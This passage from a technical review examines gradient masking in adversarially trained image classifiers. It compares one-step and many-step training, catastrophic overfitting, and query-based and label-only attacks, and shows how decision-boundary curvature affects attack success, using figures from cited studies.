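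The gradient on the adversarially trained network pointed in an unhelpful direction because the loss curved sharply right next to the data points. Unlike the gradient on the staircase, it had not vanished. Its average length was 0.17, compared with 0.10 on the ordinary network.

The share of images that each network misclassified depended on how the attacker built the changes, with a radius of 16/256:

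| Attack | Ordinary Inception-v3 | One-step-trained Inception-v3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.0% | 22.0% |
| One step, using the network's own gradient | 69.6% | 26.6% |
| One step, transferred from Inception-v4 | 43.8% | 36.3% |
| Two steps, using the network's own gradient | 86.3% | 58.3% |
| A random step, then one gradient step | 80.0% | 64.8% |

The trained network looked almost immune to attacks that used its own gradient, but it made more errors on images built for a different network, which an attacker could produce without seeing the trained network's weights. Adding a small random step before the gradient step moved the attack past the sharply curved region and raised the error rate from 26.6% to 64.8%, which was more damaging than taking two gradient steps. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that the local gradients were worse than random directions for finding adversarial examples.

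Images built on the trained network were also weak against other networks. They fooled the ordinary Inception-v3 36.4% of the time, compared with 43.8% for images built on Inception-v4. So the trained network had made the attack itself weaker, in addition to adapting to one kind of attack.

Training still gave some protection. Transferred images caused errors 36.3% of the time on the trained network and 43.8% on the ordinary one. The much larger improvement in the white-box test was mistaken for protection against every attacker.

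Tramèr and colleagues proposed ensemble adversarial training, which uses other, fixed networks to generate some of the adversarial training images, so the model being trained can't weaken those images by changing its own gradient. With this method, the one-step attack reached 13% to 18% of the iterative attack's loss, up from 7%. For Inception-v3, the highest error rate under a set of transfer attacks fell from 40.8% to as low as 33.4%.

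These results are now mainly of historical interest. In a note added in April 2020, Tramèr and colleagues report that newer transfer attacks had cut the accuracy of their most robust ImageNet model to 22%. They also say that other researchers had superseded their results by making multi-step adversarial training work on ImageNet.

### Catastrophic overfitting

Developers still use one-step training because it takes much less compute than running a multi-step attack on every batch. *FastAT Benchmark* (2026) describes its best-known failure, catastrophic overfitting, as a central obstacle to fast adversarial training. Partway through a run, the model suddenly loses nearly all its robustness while its accuracy on unaltered images stays high. *SORA* (2026) adds that accuracy against FGSM rises rapidly at the same time, so the model appears to be improving.

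To see what happens during the collapse, Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, retrained a CIFAR-10 network with plain FGSM at a radius of 8/255. In one run, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 45% to 0.5% in a single epoch, meaning one pass through the training data. Pan also saved the weights every 100 batches. Between two of these checkpoints:

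- accuracy on unaltered images rose from 73% to 80%;
- accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%;
- the cosine similarity between the training attack's direction and PGD's direction fell from 0.82 to 0.00.

After the collapse, the training attack no longer produced inputs that fooled the model, so the model was in effect training on ordinary images. A weak test, three-step PGD with steps of 2/255, also failed to reveal the problem. Accuracy under that test rose to 86% while ten-step PGD was defeating the model.

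Pan also examined why training does not recover, by comparing the current weights with a running average of recent weights. The average stayed robust throughout. Moving gradually from the average to the collapsed weights changed the training loss by at most 7.5% but removed 69% to 77% of the robustness. Minimising the training loss therefore did little to move the weights back.

This suggested resetting the weights to their running average when accuracy under ten-step PGD drops on held-out images. Pan combined the reset with a training method that also penalises differences between the model's outputs on clean and altered images. None of these runs collapsed, and the CIFAR-10 models kept 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks that includes Square Attack. The reset does not fix plain FGSM training, where the running average eventually drifts as well.

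Researchers have not settled on one explanation for the collapse. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) likens it to a backdoor, in which a network responds to a particular trigger pattern. Researchers have proposed many remedies, including random starts, adaptive step sizes and penalties that keep the gradient's direction consistent across the perturbation set.

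Adding a random start to one-step training does not always make a network robust. When Tramèr and colleagues trained an MNIST network on images altered by a random step and one gradient step, it classified more than 90% of such images correctly, but only 18.0% under twenty-step PGD. They noted in 2020 that later researchers made a similar method work by tuning the step sizes and stopping training early. One-step training can therefore produce real robustness, but high accuracy against the training attack is weak evidence of it.

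### Query-based attacks on these models

The transfer results show that errors remained, but not whether an attacker could find them by querying the model. *Practical Black-box Attacks on Deep Neural Networks using Efficient Query Mechanisms* (Bhagoji, He and colleagues, 2018) tested this. The attacker estimates the gradient of the margin by raising and lowering each input value, takes a small step and repeats the process. A full attack takes about 60,000 queries per image. Another version measures one slope for each random group of eight values and takes about 8,000.

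They ran both versions on networks trained in three ways, with a radius of 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10. The table gives the attack success rates:

| Network | One step, true gradient | Many steps, true gradient | Many steps, about 60,000 queries | Many steps, about 8,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, one-step training | 2.9% | 78.5% | 76.5% | 27.5% |
| MNIST, ensemble training | 6.2% | 96.2% | 96.4% | 32.0% |
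| MNIST, many-step training | 7.3% | 11.0% | 11.6% | 3.0% |
| CIFAR-10, one-step training | 8.9% | 100% | 100% | 98.0% |
| CIFAR-10, ensemble training | 13.3% | 100% | 100% | 90.8% |
| CIFAR-10, many-step training | 50.4% | 57.3% | 54.6% | 42.4% |

A developer who tested the one-step-trained MNIST network with a one-step attack would have measured a success rate of 2.9%. An attacker without access to gradients, but with enough queries, succeeded on 76.5% of images. A white-box attacker who took many steps did just as well, so the gap comes from the number of steps. In this case, a multi-step white-box test would have revealed the weakness without a query-based attack.

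The last column shows that one-step training can still make an attack harder. On MNIST, it cut the success rate of the 8,000-query attack by about 70 percentage points, from 98.4% on an ordinary network. Part of this protection depended on how the attacker grouped the input values. When the groups were based on the directions in which the data vary most, the same number of queries succeeded on 50.7% of images. On CIFAR-10, one-step training gave almost no protection. The attack succeeded on 99.0% of images against the ordinary network and 98.0% against the trained one.

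Many-step training held up much better on MNIST. The CIFAR-10 result is harder to interpret because that network misclassified 21% of images even without an attack. Bhagoji and colleagues suggest that the network was too small for many-step training to work well.

Alzantot and colleagues used GenAttack against one of the ensemble-trained ImageNet models that Tramèr and colleagues had released. They tested 100 images, with a random target class for each, a radius of 0.05 on a 0-to-1 scale and a limit of a million queries. The attack succeeded on 95% of the images, compared with 100% for an ordinary Inception-v3. The median number of queries for a successful attack was 21,966, compared with 11,081 for the ordinary model.

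Ensemble training roughly doubled the number of queries GenAttack needed but stopped it on only a few images. The training was designed to resist adversarial images built on other networks, whereas GenAttack builds each image by testing it on the target itself. A white-box attack succeeded on 100% of images against both models, so here too a strong enough search could find the errors. ZOO, an older query-based method that estimates the gradient one value at a time, succeeded on only 6% of images, and an evaluator who tried it alone would have thought the model nearly secure.

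### Defences that looked stronger under PGD

Masking can also affect defences that perform well against many gradient steps. Chen and Gu tested RayS in 2020 on three CIFAR-10 defences that reported better robust accuracy than standard adversarial training. Each defence changes the inner maximisation:

- **Sensible adversarial training** stops altering a training image as soon as the model gets it wrong.
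- **Feature scattering** generates its altered images without using the labels.
- **Adversarial interpolation** alters both the training images and their labels.

None of them simply looks for the largest loss on the correct label. Chen and Gu compared them with standard PGD training and TRADES on 1,000 test images, at a radius of 0.031 and with up to 40,000 queries per image. The figures are the share of images still classified correctly:

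| Training method | PGD, 100 steps | PGD on the margin, 100 steps | Square Attack | RayS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard PGD training | 50.6% | 51.5% | 52.7% | 54.0% |
| TRADES | 56.3% | 55.3% | 56.1% | 57.3% |
| Sensible adversarial training | 60.1% | 57.9% | 58.2% | 42.5% |
| Feature scattering | 70.4% | 54.8% | 55.3% | 44.5% |
| Adversarial interpolation | 75.3% | 68.9% | 69.0% | 46.9% |

RayS reversed the ranking even though it uses only the model's predicted labels. Adversarial interpolation had seemed to beat standard PGD training by about 25 percentage points, but under RayS it was 7 points worse. RayS also found a shorter average distance to the decision boundary for the three newer defences, about 0.03 compared with 0.038 for standard PGD training and 0.040 for TRADES.

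Hidden gradients are only part of the explanation, because the attack's loss also matters. On feature scattering, switching PGD from the cross-entropy loss to the margin loss lowered accuracy from 70.4% to 54.8%. Square Attack, which also uses the margin loss but no gradients, gave almost the same result. Chen and Gu point out that attacks with the same loss often perform alike, whether or not they have access to the model's weights. RayS avoids the weaknesses of both losses because it compares distances to the decision boundary.

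A white-box attacker with a better objective can do even more damage. In *Adversarial Distributional Training for Robust Deep Learning*, Dong, Deng and colleagues (2020) tested feature scattering with an attack on the network's internal features. Accuracy was 37.45% under this attack, compared with 68.81% under 100-step PGD. An attacker with a suitable objective could still find errors by following gradients.

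### Logit pairing and the limits of gradient estimation

Logit pairing is another defence whose reported robustness did not last. Logits are a model's class scores before it converts them to probabilities. In *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018) trained models to give similar logits to pairs of images. When they paired clean images with their adversarial versions, accuracy on ImageNet under white-box PGD rose from 1.5% to 27.9%. They also reported that versions pairing only clean images, which needed less computation, were competitive with adversarial training on two datasets.

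Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018), in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, examined two of the cheaper versions. Clean logit pairing matches the logits of different clean images, and logit squeezing keeps the logits small. Neither trains on adversarial examples, so they show what masking looks like without the benefits of adversarial training. These were the accuracies on MNIST at a radius of 0.3:

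| Attack | Clean logit pairing | Logit squeezing | Many-step adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.8% | 98.8% | 98.9% |
| PGD, 40 small steps | 62.4% | 70.6% | 95.2% |
| PGD, 200 large steps | 29.1% | 39.0% | 92.7% |
| PGD, 200 large steps, 10,000 restarts | 4.1% | 5.0% | 88.0% |
| SPSA | 44.8% | 54.1% | 92.9% |

Logit squeezing seemed to protect about 70% of images against PGD with the usual settings. Almost all of that protection disappeared when the attack used larger steps and thousands of random starts. The adversarially trained network lost only about 7 points under the same stronger attack.

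SPSA, the query-based attack in this comparison, only partly succeeded. Mosbach and colleagues found that the loss surfaces of these models can contain many local maxima, points where every small move lowers the loss even though it is higher elsewhere. An attacker who estimates the slope from queries can get stuck at these points, as PGD does.

Square Attack was much more effective. In 2019, Andriushchenko and colleagues ran it once per image on the same models, using up to 20,000 queries. It reduced accuracy to 6.1% for clean logit pairing and 2.6% for logit squeezing, about as low as PGD had with 10,000 restarts. Square Attack can switch a whole block of pixels from one end of the permitted range to the other, so a single query can test a point well beyond the nearest local maximum.

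Two other score-based attacks did worse on these models. Bandits, which estimates gradients, reduced accuracy to 33.3% and 37.3%. SignHunter, which searches for the signs of the gradient, reduced it only to 62.1% and 65.7%, barely below the accuracy under ordinary PGD. Gradient masking can therefore stop some query-based attacks too, particularly those whose search imitates a gradient method.

The version of logit pairing that uses adversarial examples did better on MNIST, where it was about as robust as adversarial training alone. On larger images its advantage mostly disappeared. Kannan and colleagues had released a model for Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet. Mosbach and colleagues reduced its accuracy from 31.8% to 3.6% by attacking it with more steps and restarts.

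### A 2026 example: classifiers trained by reinforcement learning

New training methods can still produce the same illusion. In *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (June 2026), Zou, Singelée and colleagues trained image classifiers by trial and error. The model picks a label, sometimes at random, and receives a reward if the label is correct. The researchers tested both these classifiers and ordinary ones with gradient attacks and Square Attack.

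| CIFAR-10 network | PGD | Auto-PGD | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 5.00% | 15.42% | 11.60% |
| Reinforcement learning | 55.77% | 16.71% | 11.96% |
| Ordinary plus adversarial training | 4.96% | 24.87% | 19.55% |
| Reinforcement learning plus adversarial training | 48.63% | 36.27% | 32.41% |

Auto-PGD is a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. The ordinary network did better against it than against plain PGD, which suggests that the tests used different perturbation sizes. It is therefore more useful to compare networks under the same attack.

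Training with reinforcement learning raised accuracy under PGD by about 50 percentage points but made almost no difference under Square Attack. Zou and colleagues traced the PGD result to small gradients whose direction kept changing. On an ordinary network, successive PGD gradients had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, so the attack moved steadily in one direction. On the network trained with reinforcement learning, the similarity fell as low as −0.2, so each step could partly undo the last. Adversarial images built on an ordinary network still reduced this network's accuracy to 8.29%.

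The ranking under PGD was also misleading. Reinforcement learning alone was more accurate than reinforcement learning combined with adversarial training under PGD, but the combination was nearly three times as accurate under Square Attack. The combination also beat ordinary adversarial training by about 13 points under Square Attack and 11 under Auto-PGD. Reinforcement learning may therefore add some robustness when combined with adversarial training, although on its own it mainly disrupted PGD.

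### Why many-step training usually avoids masking

Many-step PGD training makes gradient masking harder because the attack recomputes the gradient as it moves. A sharp curve in the loss near the data point can defeat a single step, but defeating seven or more steps from a random start requires misleading gradients over a much larger region. Learning to classify nearby inputs correctly is then more often the easier way to lower the loss.

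Dong and colleagues checked for masking by attacking a PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network with SPSA. They ran 100 iterations with increasingly large batches, since a larger batch gives a better gradient estimate:

| Attack | Accuracy of the PGD-trained network |
|---|---|
| SPSA, batch of 256 | 60.67% |
| SPSA, batch of 512 | 58.10% |
| SPSA, batch of 1,024 | 55.82% |
| SPSA, batch of 2,048 | 54.37% |
| PGD, 100 steps | 49.40% |

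SPSA always found fewer errors than PGD. Dong and colleagues took this as evidence of real robustness, because a search that doesn't use the gradients might have done better if they had been badly misleading. By contrast, an FGSM-trained network in the same study had 79.86% accuracy under FGSM but only 0.12% under twenty-step PGD.

The SPSA check has two limitations. Accuracy was still falling at the largest batch size, so more queries would probably have found more errors. The attack also moved each pixel by only 0.001 when estimating the gradient, about a quarter of the smallest step in an 8-bit image. Probes this close together can miss changes that appear over longer distances, as in the staircase example.

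The results from Chen and Gu are more convincing on this point because Square Attack and RayS both test large changes. These attacks exposed weaknesses in feature scattering and adversarial interpolation, but neither found substantially more errors than white-box PGD in models trained with many-step methods (standard PGD training and TRADES).

Adversarial training can leave some gradient masking in place. On MNIST, Andriushchenko and colleagues ran the black-box Square Attack 50 times per image against a TRADES model and reduced its accuracy to 92.58%, slightly lower than the 93.33% reached by the best white-box attack. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*, included Square Attack in AutoAttack alongside three gradient attacks, partly because some attacks fail badly on particular classifiers. In their tests,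 at least one of the four attacks always worked well.

A model trained against many-step attacks can also have misleading gradients when the attacker changes the norm. Mądry and colleagues trained an MNIST network against ℓ∞ changes, and Andriushchenko and colleagues attacked it with ℓ2 changes of size up to 2.0. The network's accuracy was 59.8% under PGD with 100 restarts and 16.7% under a single run of Square Attack.

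## Flatter decision boundaries and attacks that follow them

Multi-step adversarial training usually avoids gradient masking, partly because it makes the loss smoother around each input. That smoothness may also help some attacks. HopSkipJump and GeoDA use predicted labels to estimate the direction perpendicular to the decision boundary, and they work best when the boundary is nearly flat. Adversarial training could therefore move adversarial examples further from the input while making the direction toward them easier to estimate.

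### How many-step training flattens the loss

Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, measured how far the loss departs from a straight line. For a change δ, the gradient predicts that the loss will rise by δᵀ∇L(x). They define γ as the largest error in that prediction anywhere in the ε-ball, which gives a limit on the loss at any altered input:

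$$L(x+\delta) \le L(x) + |\delta^{T}\nabla L(x)| + \gamma(\varepsilon,x)$$

Training can lower a model's worst-case loss by reducing any of the three terms. A sharply curved loss defeats a one-step attack but usually not a many-step one, so only training against many-step attacks strongly favors a smaller γ.

This was tested by training a CIFAR-10 network against PGD with 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 steps at a radius of 8/255. The value of γ was around 10 with one or two steps and around 0.1 with four or more.

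In *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, Moosavi-Dezfooli et al. (2018) trained an ordinary ResNet-18 for 20 more epochs on CIFAR-10 images altered by DeepFool, and compared the network before and after this adversarial training. DeepFool is a white-box attack that treats the network as linear around the current input, moves to the nearest point where the linear version changes class, and repeats. After the extra training, the decision boundary was further from the images and visibly flatter. The curvature of the loss, averaged over 100 test images, also fell sharply.

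The flatter network responded differently to simple and complex attacks. These were the accuracies at a radius of 4/255:

| Network | FGSM | DeepFool | PGD, 7 steps | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 38.0% | 11.0% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| After adversarial training | 61.0% | 57.5% | 57.2% | 56.9% |

Twenty attack steps did far more damage than one on the ordinary network, but only slightly more on the trained network. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues describe such trained networks as "easier to fool" in this limited sense. Even so, the trained network did better under the strongest of these attacks than the ordinary network did under the weakest.

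They also tested whether low curvature causes robustness or merely accompanies it, by training networks with a direct penalty on curvature and no adversarial examples. A ResNet-18 trained this way was 36.3% accurate under twenty-step PGD at 8/255, compared with 43.7% after adversarial training and 0.0% after ordinary training. Qin and colleagues later ran a much stronger white-box attack on a network trained with this penalty, and it was still 37.57% accurate. Low curvature can therefore provide much of the robustness by itself.

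### Why low curvature moves errors further away

A curved loss can climb faster than its initial slope suggests, so the attacker reaches an error sooner. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues express this as a pair of bounds. Let c be the amount by which the loss must rise before the model is wrong, g the gradient at the input, ν the largest curvature of the loss in any direction, and u that direction. Assume that a quadratic curve describes the loss well nearby. A curve that starts with slope s and has curvature ν rises by c over a distance q(s), and the size of the smallest ℓ2 change r* that causes an error lies between two such distances:

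$$q(\|g\|) \le \|r^*\| \le q(|g^{T}u|), \qquad \text{where } q(s)=\frac{\sqrt{s^2+2\nu c}-s}{\nu}$$

The two bounds are equal when the gradient points along u. Suppose it does, the initial slope is 1, and the loss must rise by 1. If the loss is linear, the nearest error is at distance 1. The distance falls to 0.5 if ν is 4 and to 0.33 if ν is 12.

In practice, the gradient tends to point along u. Their average cosine similarity was 0.43 on the ordinary CIFAR-10 network and 0.90 after adversarial training, so the bounds are fairly tight for the adversarially trained network. The bounds describe the effect of curvature when the slope stays the same, but real training changes both.

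### Reading the boundary's direction from labels

Flatness also affects how much an attacker learns from labels. The attacker estimates the boundary's normal from the labels of slightly shifted copies of a boundary image. If the boundary is flat, each label shows which side of a plane the copy is on, but if it curves, some labels don't match the plane and partly cancel the useful ones.

Suppose, for illustration, that an input has 10,000 values, the attacker takes random steps of length 0.1, and the boundary is part of a large sphere of radius R. With so many dimensions, a random step is almost parallel to the boundary, and its component along the normal is typically only 0.1/√10,000 = 0.001. Over the same step, the boundary curves away from its tangent plane by about 0.1²/(2R).

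| Radius of the boundary | Bend over one step | Labels that don't match the plane | Extra queries for the same accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.00005 | About 2% | Under 1% |
| 10 | 0.0005 | About 19% | About 28% |
| 1 | 0.005 | About 50% | Far too many to be practical |

Flattening the boundary from a radius of curvature of 1 to 10 helps this attacker a lot, but flattening it further to 100 helps little. The attacker can also take shorter steps. With steps of 0.01, a boundary of radius 1 hinders the attacker no more than one of radius 10 did with the longer steps, because the amount the boundary bends over a step shrinks with the square of the step's length. Shorter steps require the attacker to start closer to the boundary, which takes a few more binary search queries.

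Chen and colleagues prove a bound on this error for HopSkipJump. Let F be the highest probability of any wrong class minus the probability of the correct class, so that F is zero on the boundary. If v is the direction the attacker estimates at a boundary point x, then:

$$\cos\angle\big(\mathbb{E}[v],\,\nabla F(x)\big) \ge 1-\frac{9K^2h^2d^2}{8\,\|\nabla F(x)\|^2}$$

- E[v] is the average estimate over all possible random steps, and ∇F(x) points along the true normal. A cosine of 1 means that they agree exactly.
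- K is the fastest rate at which the gradient of F can change with distance. If F is linear, K is zero and so is the error.
- h is the length of the random steps.
- d is the number of input values.
- ‖∇F(x)‖ is the steepness of F at the boundary. The boundary can curve no more sharply than K divided by this steepness.

In an invented example, a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, the steps have length 0.01 and the ratio K/‖∇F‖ is 0.01. The bound guarantees a cosine of at least 0.894, so the average estimate is within 27 degrees of the normal. Halving the ratio reduces this limit to about 13 degrees.

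HopSkipJump sets h to D/d, where D is the distance between the current altered image and the original. The d then cancels out and the error term becomes (9/8)(KD/‖∇F‖)², which depends on the boundary's curvature multiplied by the distance. Adversarial training lowers the curvature, but it also leaves the attacker farther from the original image late in the search. If the boundary became ten times flatter and the attack ended seventeen times farther away, the guarantee would get weaker.

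The bound also leaves out the random error from a limited number of queries. On a perfectly flat boundary, an estimate from B labels has a typical cosine of about √(2B/πd) with the true normal, as long as B is much smaller than d. With 100 labels, the cosine is 0.14 for a CIFAR-10 image, which is an angle of about 82 degrees from the true normal. For an ImageNet image, it is about 0.02, or 89 degrees. Such estimates are still better than a random guess, but their error comes mostly from the small number of queries, and a flatter boundary does not reduce that error.

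### Robustness gain on ImageNet

In 2021, Rahmati and colleagues tested whether label-only attackers benefit from the flatness that adversarial training creates. They ran the Boundary Attack, HopSkipJump and GeoDA on an ordinary ResNet-50 and an adversarially trained one, using 300 ImageNet images that both networks classified correctly. They recorded the ℓ2 size of the perturbation at each query budget.

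GeoDA and HopSkipJump found perturbations of almost the same size on the ordinary network, but GeoDA found much smaller ones than HopSkipJump on the adversarially trained network with the same number of queries. Rahmati and colleagues attribute this to GeoDA's explicit assumption that the boundary is nearly flat. According to Reza and colleagues, GeoDA also searches only low-frequency patterns by default, whereas HopSkipJump searches all dimensions. Some of GeoDA's advantage may therefore come from this restriction.

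To compare attacks, the 2021 study defines the robustness gain η as a ratio of perturbation sizes under the same attack:

$$\eta = \frac{\ell_2 \text{ size needed on the adversarially trained network}}{\ell_2 \text{ size needed on the ordinary network}}$$

DeepFool provided the white-box comparison, on 1,000 images:

| Network | Median iterations | Most iterations | ℓ2 size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | 4 | 15 | 0.209 |
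| Adversarially trained ResNet-50 | 2 | 4 | 3.618 |

The gain under DeepFool was therefore about 17. DeepFool moved much further on the trained network but finished in half as many iterations, because its linear approximation was more accurate there. Rahmati and colleagues also traced its path for a single image. On the trained network, the path was close to a straight line from the original to the adversarial image, while on the ordinary network it strayed further from that line.

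The gain was generally lower under label-only attacks and shrank as the query budget fell. The study concludes that the flatter boundary helps some black-box attackers.

### Why a low gain is not a higher vulnerability

The gain was small but above 1 at every query budget, meaning that the label-only attacks still needed larger perturbations on the adversarially trained network. If an attacker must keep the perturbation below a fixed size, a typical attack therefore needs more queries to succeed on the trained network, and it may never succeed.

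Another explanation for the low gain, simpler than flatness, is that the attacks had not finished. Label-only attacks start from heavily distorted images, so after a few queries the perturbations on both networks are still large and their ratio is well below 17. The ratio approaches 17 only as the attack nears the smallest perturbation on each network.

The next table combines the DeepFool sizes with invented figures for how far an unfinished attack overshoots them:

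| | Ordinary network | Adversarially trained network | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size found by DeepFool (measured) | 0.209 | 3.618 | 17.3 |
| Overshoot of the unfinished attack (invented) | 20 times | 2 times | |
| Size found by the unfinished attack | 4.18 | 7.24 | 1.7 |

The gain falls from 17.3 to 1.7, although the smallest perturbations haven't changed. An attacker limited to perturbations no larger than 5 would succeed against the ordinary network and fail against the trained one.

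An overshoot of 20 times is realistic for the ordinary network. Chen and colleagues report median HopSkipJump perturbations on an ordinary ResNet-50 of 9.75 after 1,000 queries, 2.30 after 5,000 and 0.84 after 20,000. These are about 47, 11 and 4 times the DeepFool figure, though the comparison is rough because the two studies used different images. As the overshoot on the ordinary network shrinks, the gain rises even if flatness has no effect. A low gain at small query budgets is therefore weak evidence that flatness helps attackers.

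A cleaner test would compare two networks whose decision boundaries are equally far from the inputs but differ in curvature. Without such a test, the comparison between GeoDA and HopSkipJump is the study's better evidence, because it changes only the attack and keeps the network and query budget the same. The gain is still a useful warning to developers that a seventeenfold improvement under DeepFool does not mean an attacker with 1,000 queries will need a perturbation seventeen times larger.

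### Attacks built to use flatness

CGBA uses the flatness of a boundary by searching along a semicircle that runs from the original image to the current boundary point. Lines from any point on a semicircle to its two ends meet at a right angle. If the boundary is flat, the line from the original image to the point where the semicircle crosses the boundary is therefore perpendicular to the boundary, which makes that crossing the closest boundary point in the plane being searched. This works even when the attacker's estimate of the boundary's normal is somewhat wrong.

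Reza and colleagues found that boundaries were much more curved in targeted attacks, where the region for the chosen class was often narrow. For these they designed CGBA-H, which uses the semicircle only to find a misclassified point near the current one, and then searches in a straight line towards the original. The median ℓ2 perturbations on an ordinary ResNet-50 were:

| Attack | Untargeted, 1,000 queries | Untargeted, 20,000 queries | Targeted, 1,000 queries | Targeted, 20,000 queries |
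|---|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | 13.42 | 1.79 | 64.27 | 7.99 |
| CGBA | 6.03 | 0.59 | 78.99 | 5.38 |
| CGBA-H | 5.78 | 0.62 | 56.01 | 4.03 |

CGBA did slightly better than CGBA-H in untargeted attacks with many queries, but clearly worse in targeted attacks, where it also did worse than HopSkipJump at 1,000 queries. Since the network was the same throughout, this is good evidence that curvature affects how well attacks of this kind work.

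Reza and colleagues also attacked an adversarially trained ResNet-50, using 200 images. CGBA and CGBA-H did much better than the other untargeted attacks, and the researchers suggest the flatter boundary as a plausible reason. But both attacks also beat the others on the ordinary network, so their lead on the adversarially trained one doesn't show that flatness was the cause.

Flatness may also help attacks that never estimate a normal. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove in *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* that attacks like RayS, which flip the signs of blocks of pixels, can approach the direction FGSM would use if they have enough queries. On an ordinary network, that direction is a poor substitute for PGD. In the ResNet-18 experiment, FGSM left 38.0% of images correctly classified and twenty-step PGD left 0.2%. After adversarial training the figures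 were 61.0% and 56.9%, so an attacker who recovered only the FGSM direction would do nearly as well as one using PGD, though they would still fail on more images than before the training.

Recovering the whole direction takes many queries. By Liu and colleagues' formula for purely random guessing, with its unknown constant set to 1, a CIFAR-10 attacker would need about 15 trillion guesses for an even chance of reaching a cosine of 0.1. RayS needs far fewer queries because it changes large blocks first. An attacker also doesn't need every sign. Liu and colleagues cite earlier results in which the correct signs for the largest 20% to 30% of gradient entries were enough for success rates above 70%.

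### Smoother models under Square Attack

Zimmer and Karame reach what looks like the opposite conclusion. They argue that smoother models are harder to fool with query-based attacks and easier to fool with transfer attacks. For query-based attacks, they rely on a simpler form of the bounds from Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues:

$$\frac{c}{\|g\|}-\frac{2\nu c^2}{\|g\|^3} \le \|r^*\| \le \frac{c}{|g^{T}u|}$$

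A larger curvature ν lowers the left-hand side, so the model may have errors closer to the input. The bound applies to the smallest perturbation and does not account for the number of queries needed to find it.

For transfer attacks, they bound the probability that a change built on a surrogate model also fools the target. The bound is the sum of one fraction for each model. The target's fraction is:

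$$\frac{\xi}{L_{\min}-\varepsilon B\left(1+\sqrt{\tfrac{1+s}{2}}\right)-\nu\varepsilon^2}$$

Here ξ is the target's average loss on unaltered inputs, L_min is the smallest loss it would have on any input if the label were wrong, B is the largest size of its gradient, and s is the highest cosine similarity between the two models' gradients on any input. Zimmer and Karame conclude that a less smooth target is safer from transfer attacks. However, a larger ν by itself shrinks the denominator and raises the bound, so their conclusion depends on s falling enough to outweigh this. They did find that gradient similarity falls. Between a fixed surrogate and targets trained at different learning rates, the median similarity was about 0.25 at high rates and close to zero at low ones.

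They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with ordinary rather than adversarial training, changing one setting at a time. Lowering the learning rate, which controls the size of each update to the weights, produced less smooth models. They attacked 1,000 test images at a radius of 8/255, using Square Attack with only 500 queries per image and a transfer attack built on ten surrogate models. They repeated the learning-rate test on ImageNet.

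| Dataset and learning rate | Accuracy, unaltered | Accuracy, transfer attack | Accuracy, Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 0.0001 | 83% | 48% | 13% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.001 | 89% | 31% | 20% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.1 | 95% | 0% | 26% |
| ImageNet, 0.001 | 47% | 20% | 12% |
| ImageNet, 0.1 | 69% | 11% | 34% |

Higher learning rates improved accuracy under Square Attack and reduced it under the transfer attack. They also raised accuracy on unaltered images, which explains only part of the improvement under Square Attack. Accuracy under Square Attack also rose as a share of accuracy on unaltered images, from 16% to 27% on CIFAR-10 and from 26% to 49% on ImageNet.

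Averaging the outputs of three models, each trained on a different part of the CIFAR-10 data, gave the largest improvement, from 20% to 48%. The other settings mattered less for a single model. Changing the momentum, which carries part of each weight update over into the next, had almost no effect until it reached 0.99, where accuracy under Square Attack fell from about 28% to 17%.

Zimmer and Karame also searched for settings that would help against both kinds of attack. Their best single model was 51% accurate under the transfer attack and 30% under Square Attack. An adversarially trained model was 18 points more accurate under the transfer attack and 38 points more accurate under Square Attack, so tuning did not replace adversarial training. Adversarial training usually makes models smoother, yet this model resisted both attacks well, so smoothness alone does not determine how well a model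 resists transfer attacks.

### Cost per estimate and distance to travel

The two studies measured different things, so their claims can both be true of the same model. A label-only attack like HopSkipJump uses queries to estimate the boundary's direction, and repeats this until it gets close enough to the original image. A flatter boundary can reduce the number of queries each estimate needs, as Rahmati and colleagues argue. Under the bound that Zimmer and Karame use, a smoother loss tends to put the nearest misclassified point further from the original image.

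Zimmer and Karame's experiments could not have detected whether the normal took fewer queries to estimate, because Square Attack does not estimate it. In Rahmati and colleagues' experiments, perturbations were larger on the adversarially trained network at every query budget, so any queries saved on the estimates were too few to make up for the greater distance to the boundary. Because that result describes typical perturbation sizes, the attack may still find the adversarially trained network's error sooner on some images where both networks have errors within the attacker's limit.

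*Curvature Dynamic Black-box Attack* (Sun, 2025) estimates boundary curvature directly, using only labels. During a CGBA-style attack, the method fits circles through two successive boundary points and uses further queries to find which circle matches the boundary. It measures curvature relative to the current distance from the original image, so a value of 1 means the circle's radius equals that distance. This measure is close to the product of curvature and distance in HopSkipJump's error bound.

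Sun applied the method to targeted attacks on ordinary and adversarially robust classifiers, with 100 pairs of images for each. Converted back from the averages of logarithms in the study, the typical curvatures were:

| Dataset and ℓ2 distance from the original | Ordinary classifier | Robust classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 1 to 2 | 0.53 | 0.04 to 0.19 (seven models) |
| CIFAR-10, 5 to 6 | 4.2 | 0.09 to 0.48 (seven models) |
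| ImageNet, 30 to 40 | 26 | 1.2 to 2.2 (three models) |
| ImageNet, 70 to 80 | 31 | 8 to 11 (three models) |

At the same distance, every robust classifier had a flatter boundary than the ordinary one, whether it was trained against ℓ∞ or ℓ2 changes. Sun also reports that flatter models were more robust, but the ranking has exceptions. One CIFAR-10 model with 78.8% robust accuracy was flatter at every distance than another with 83.7%.

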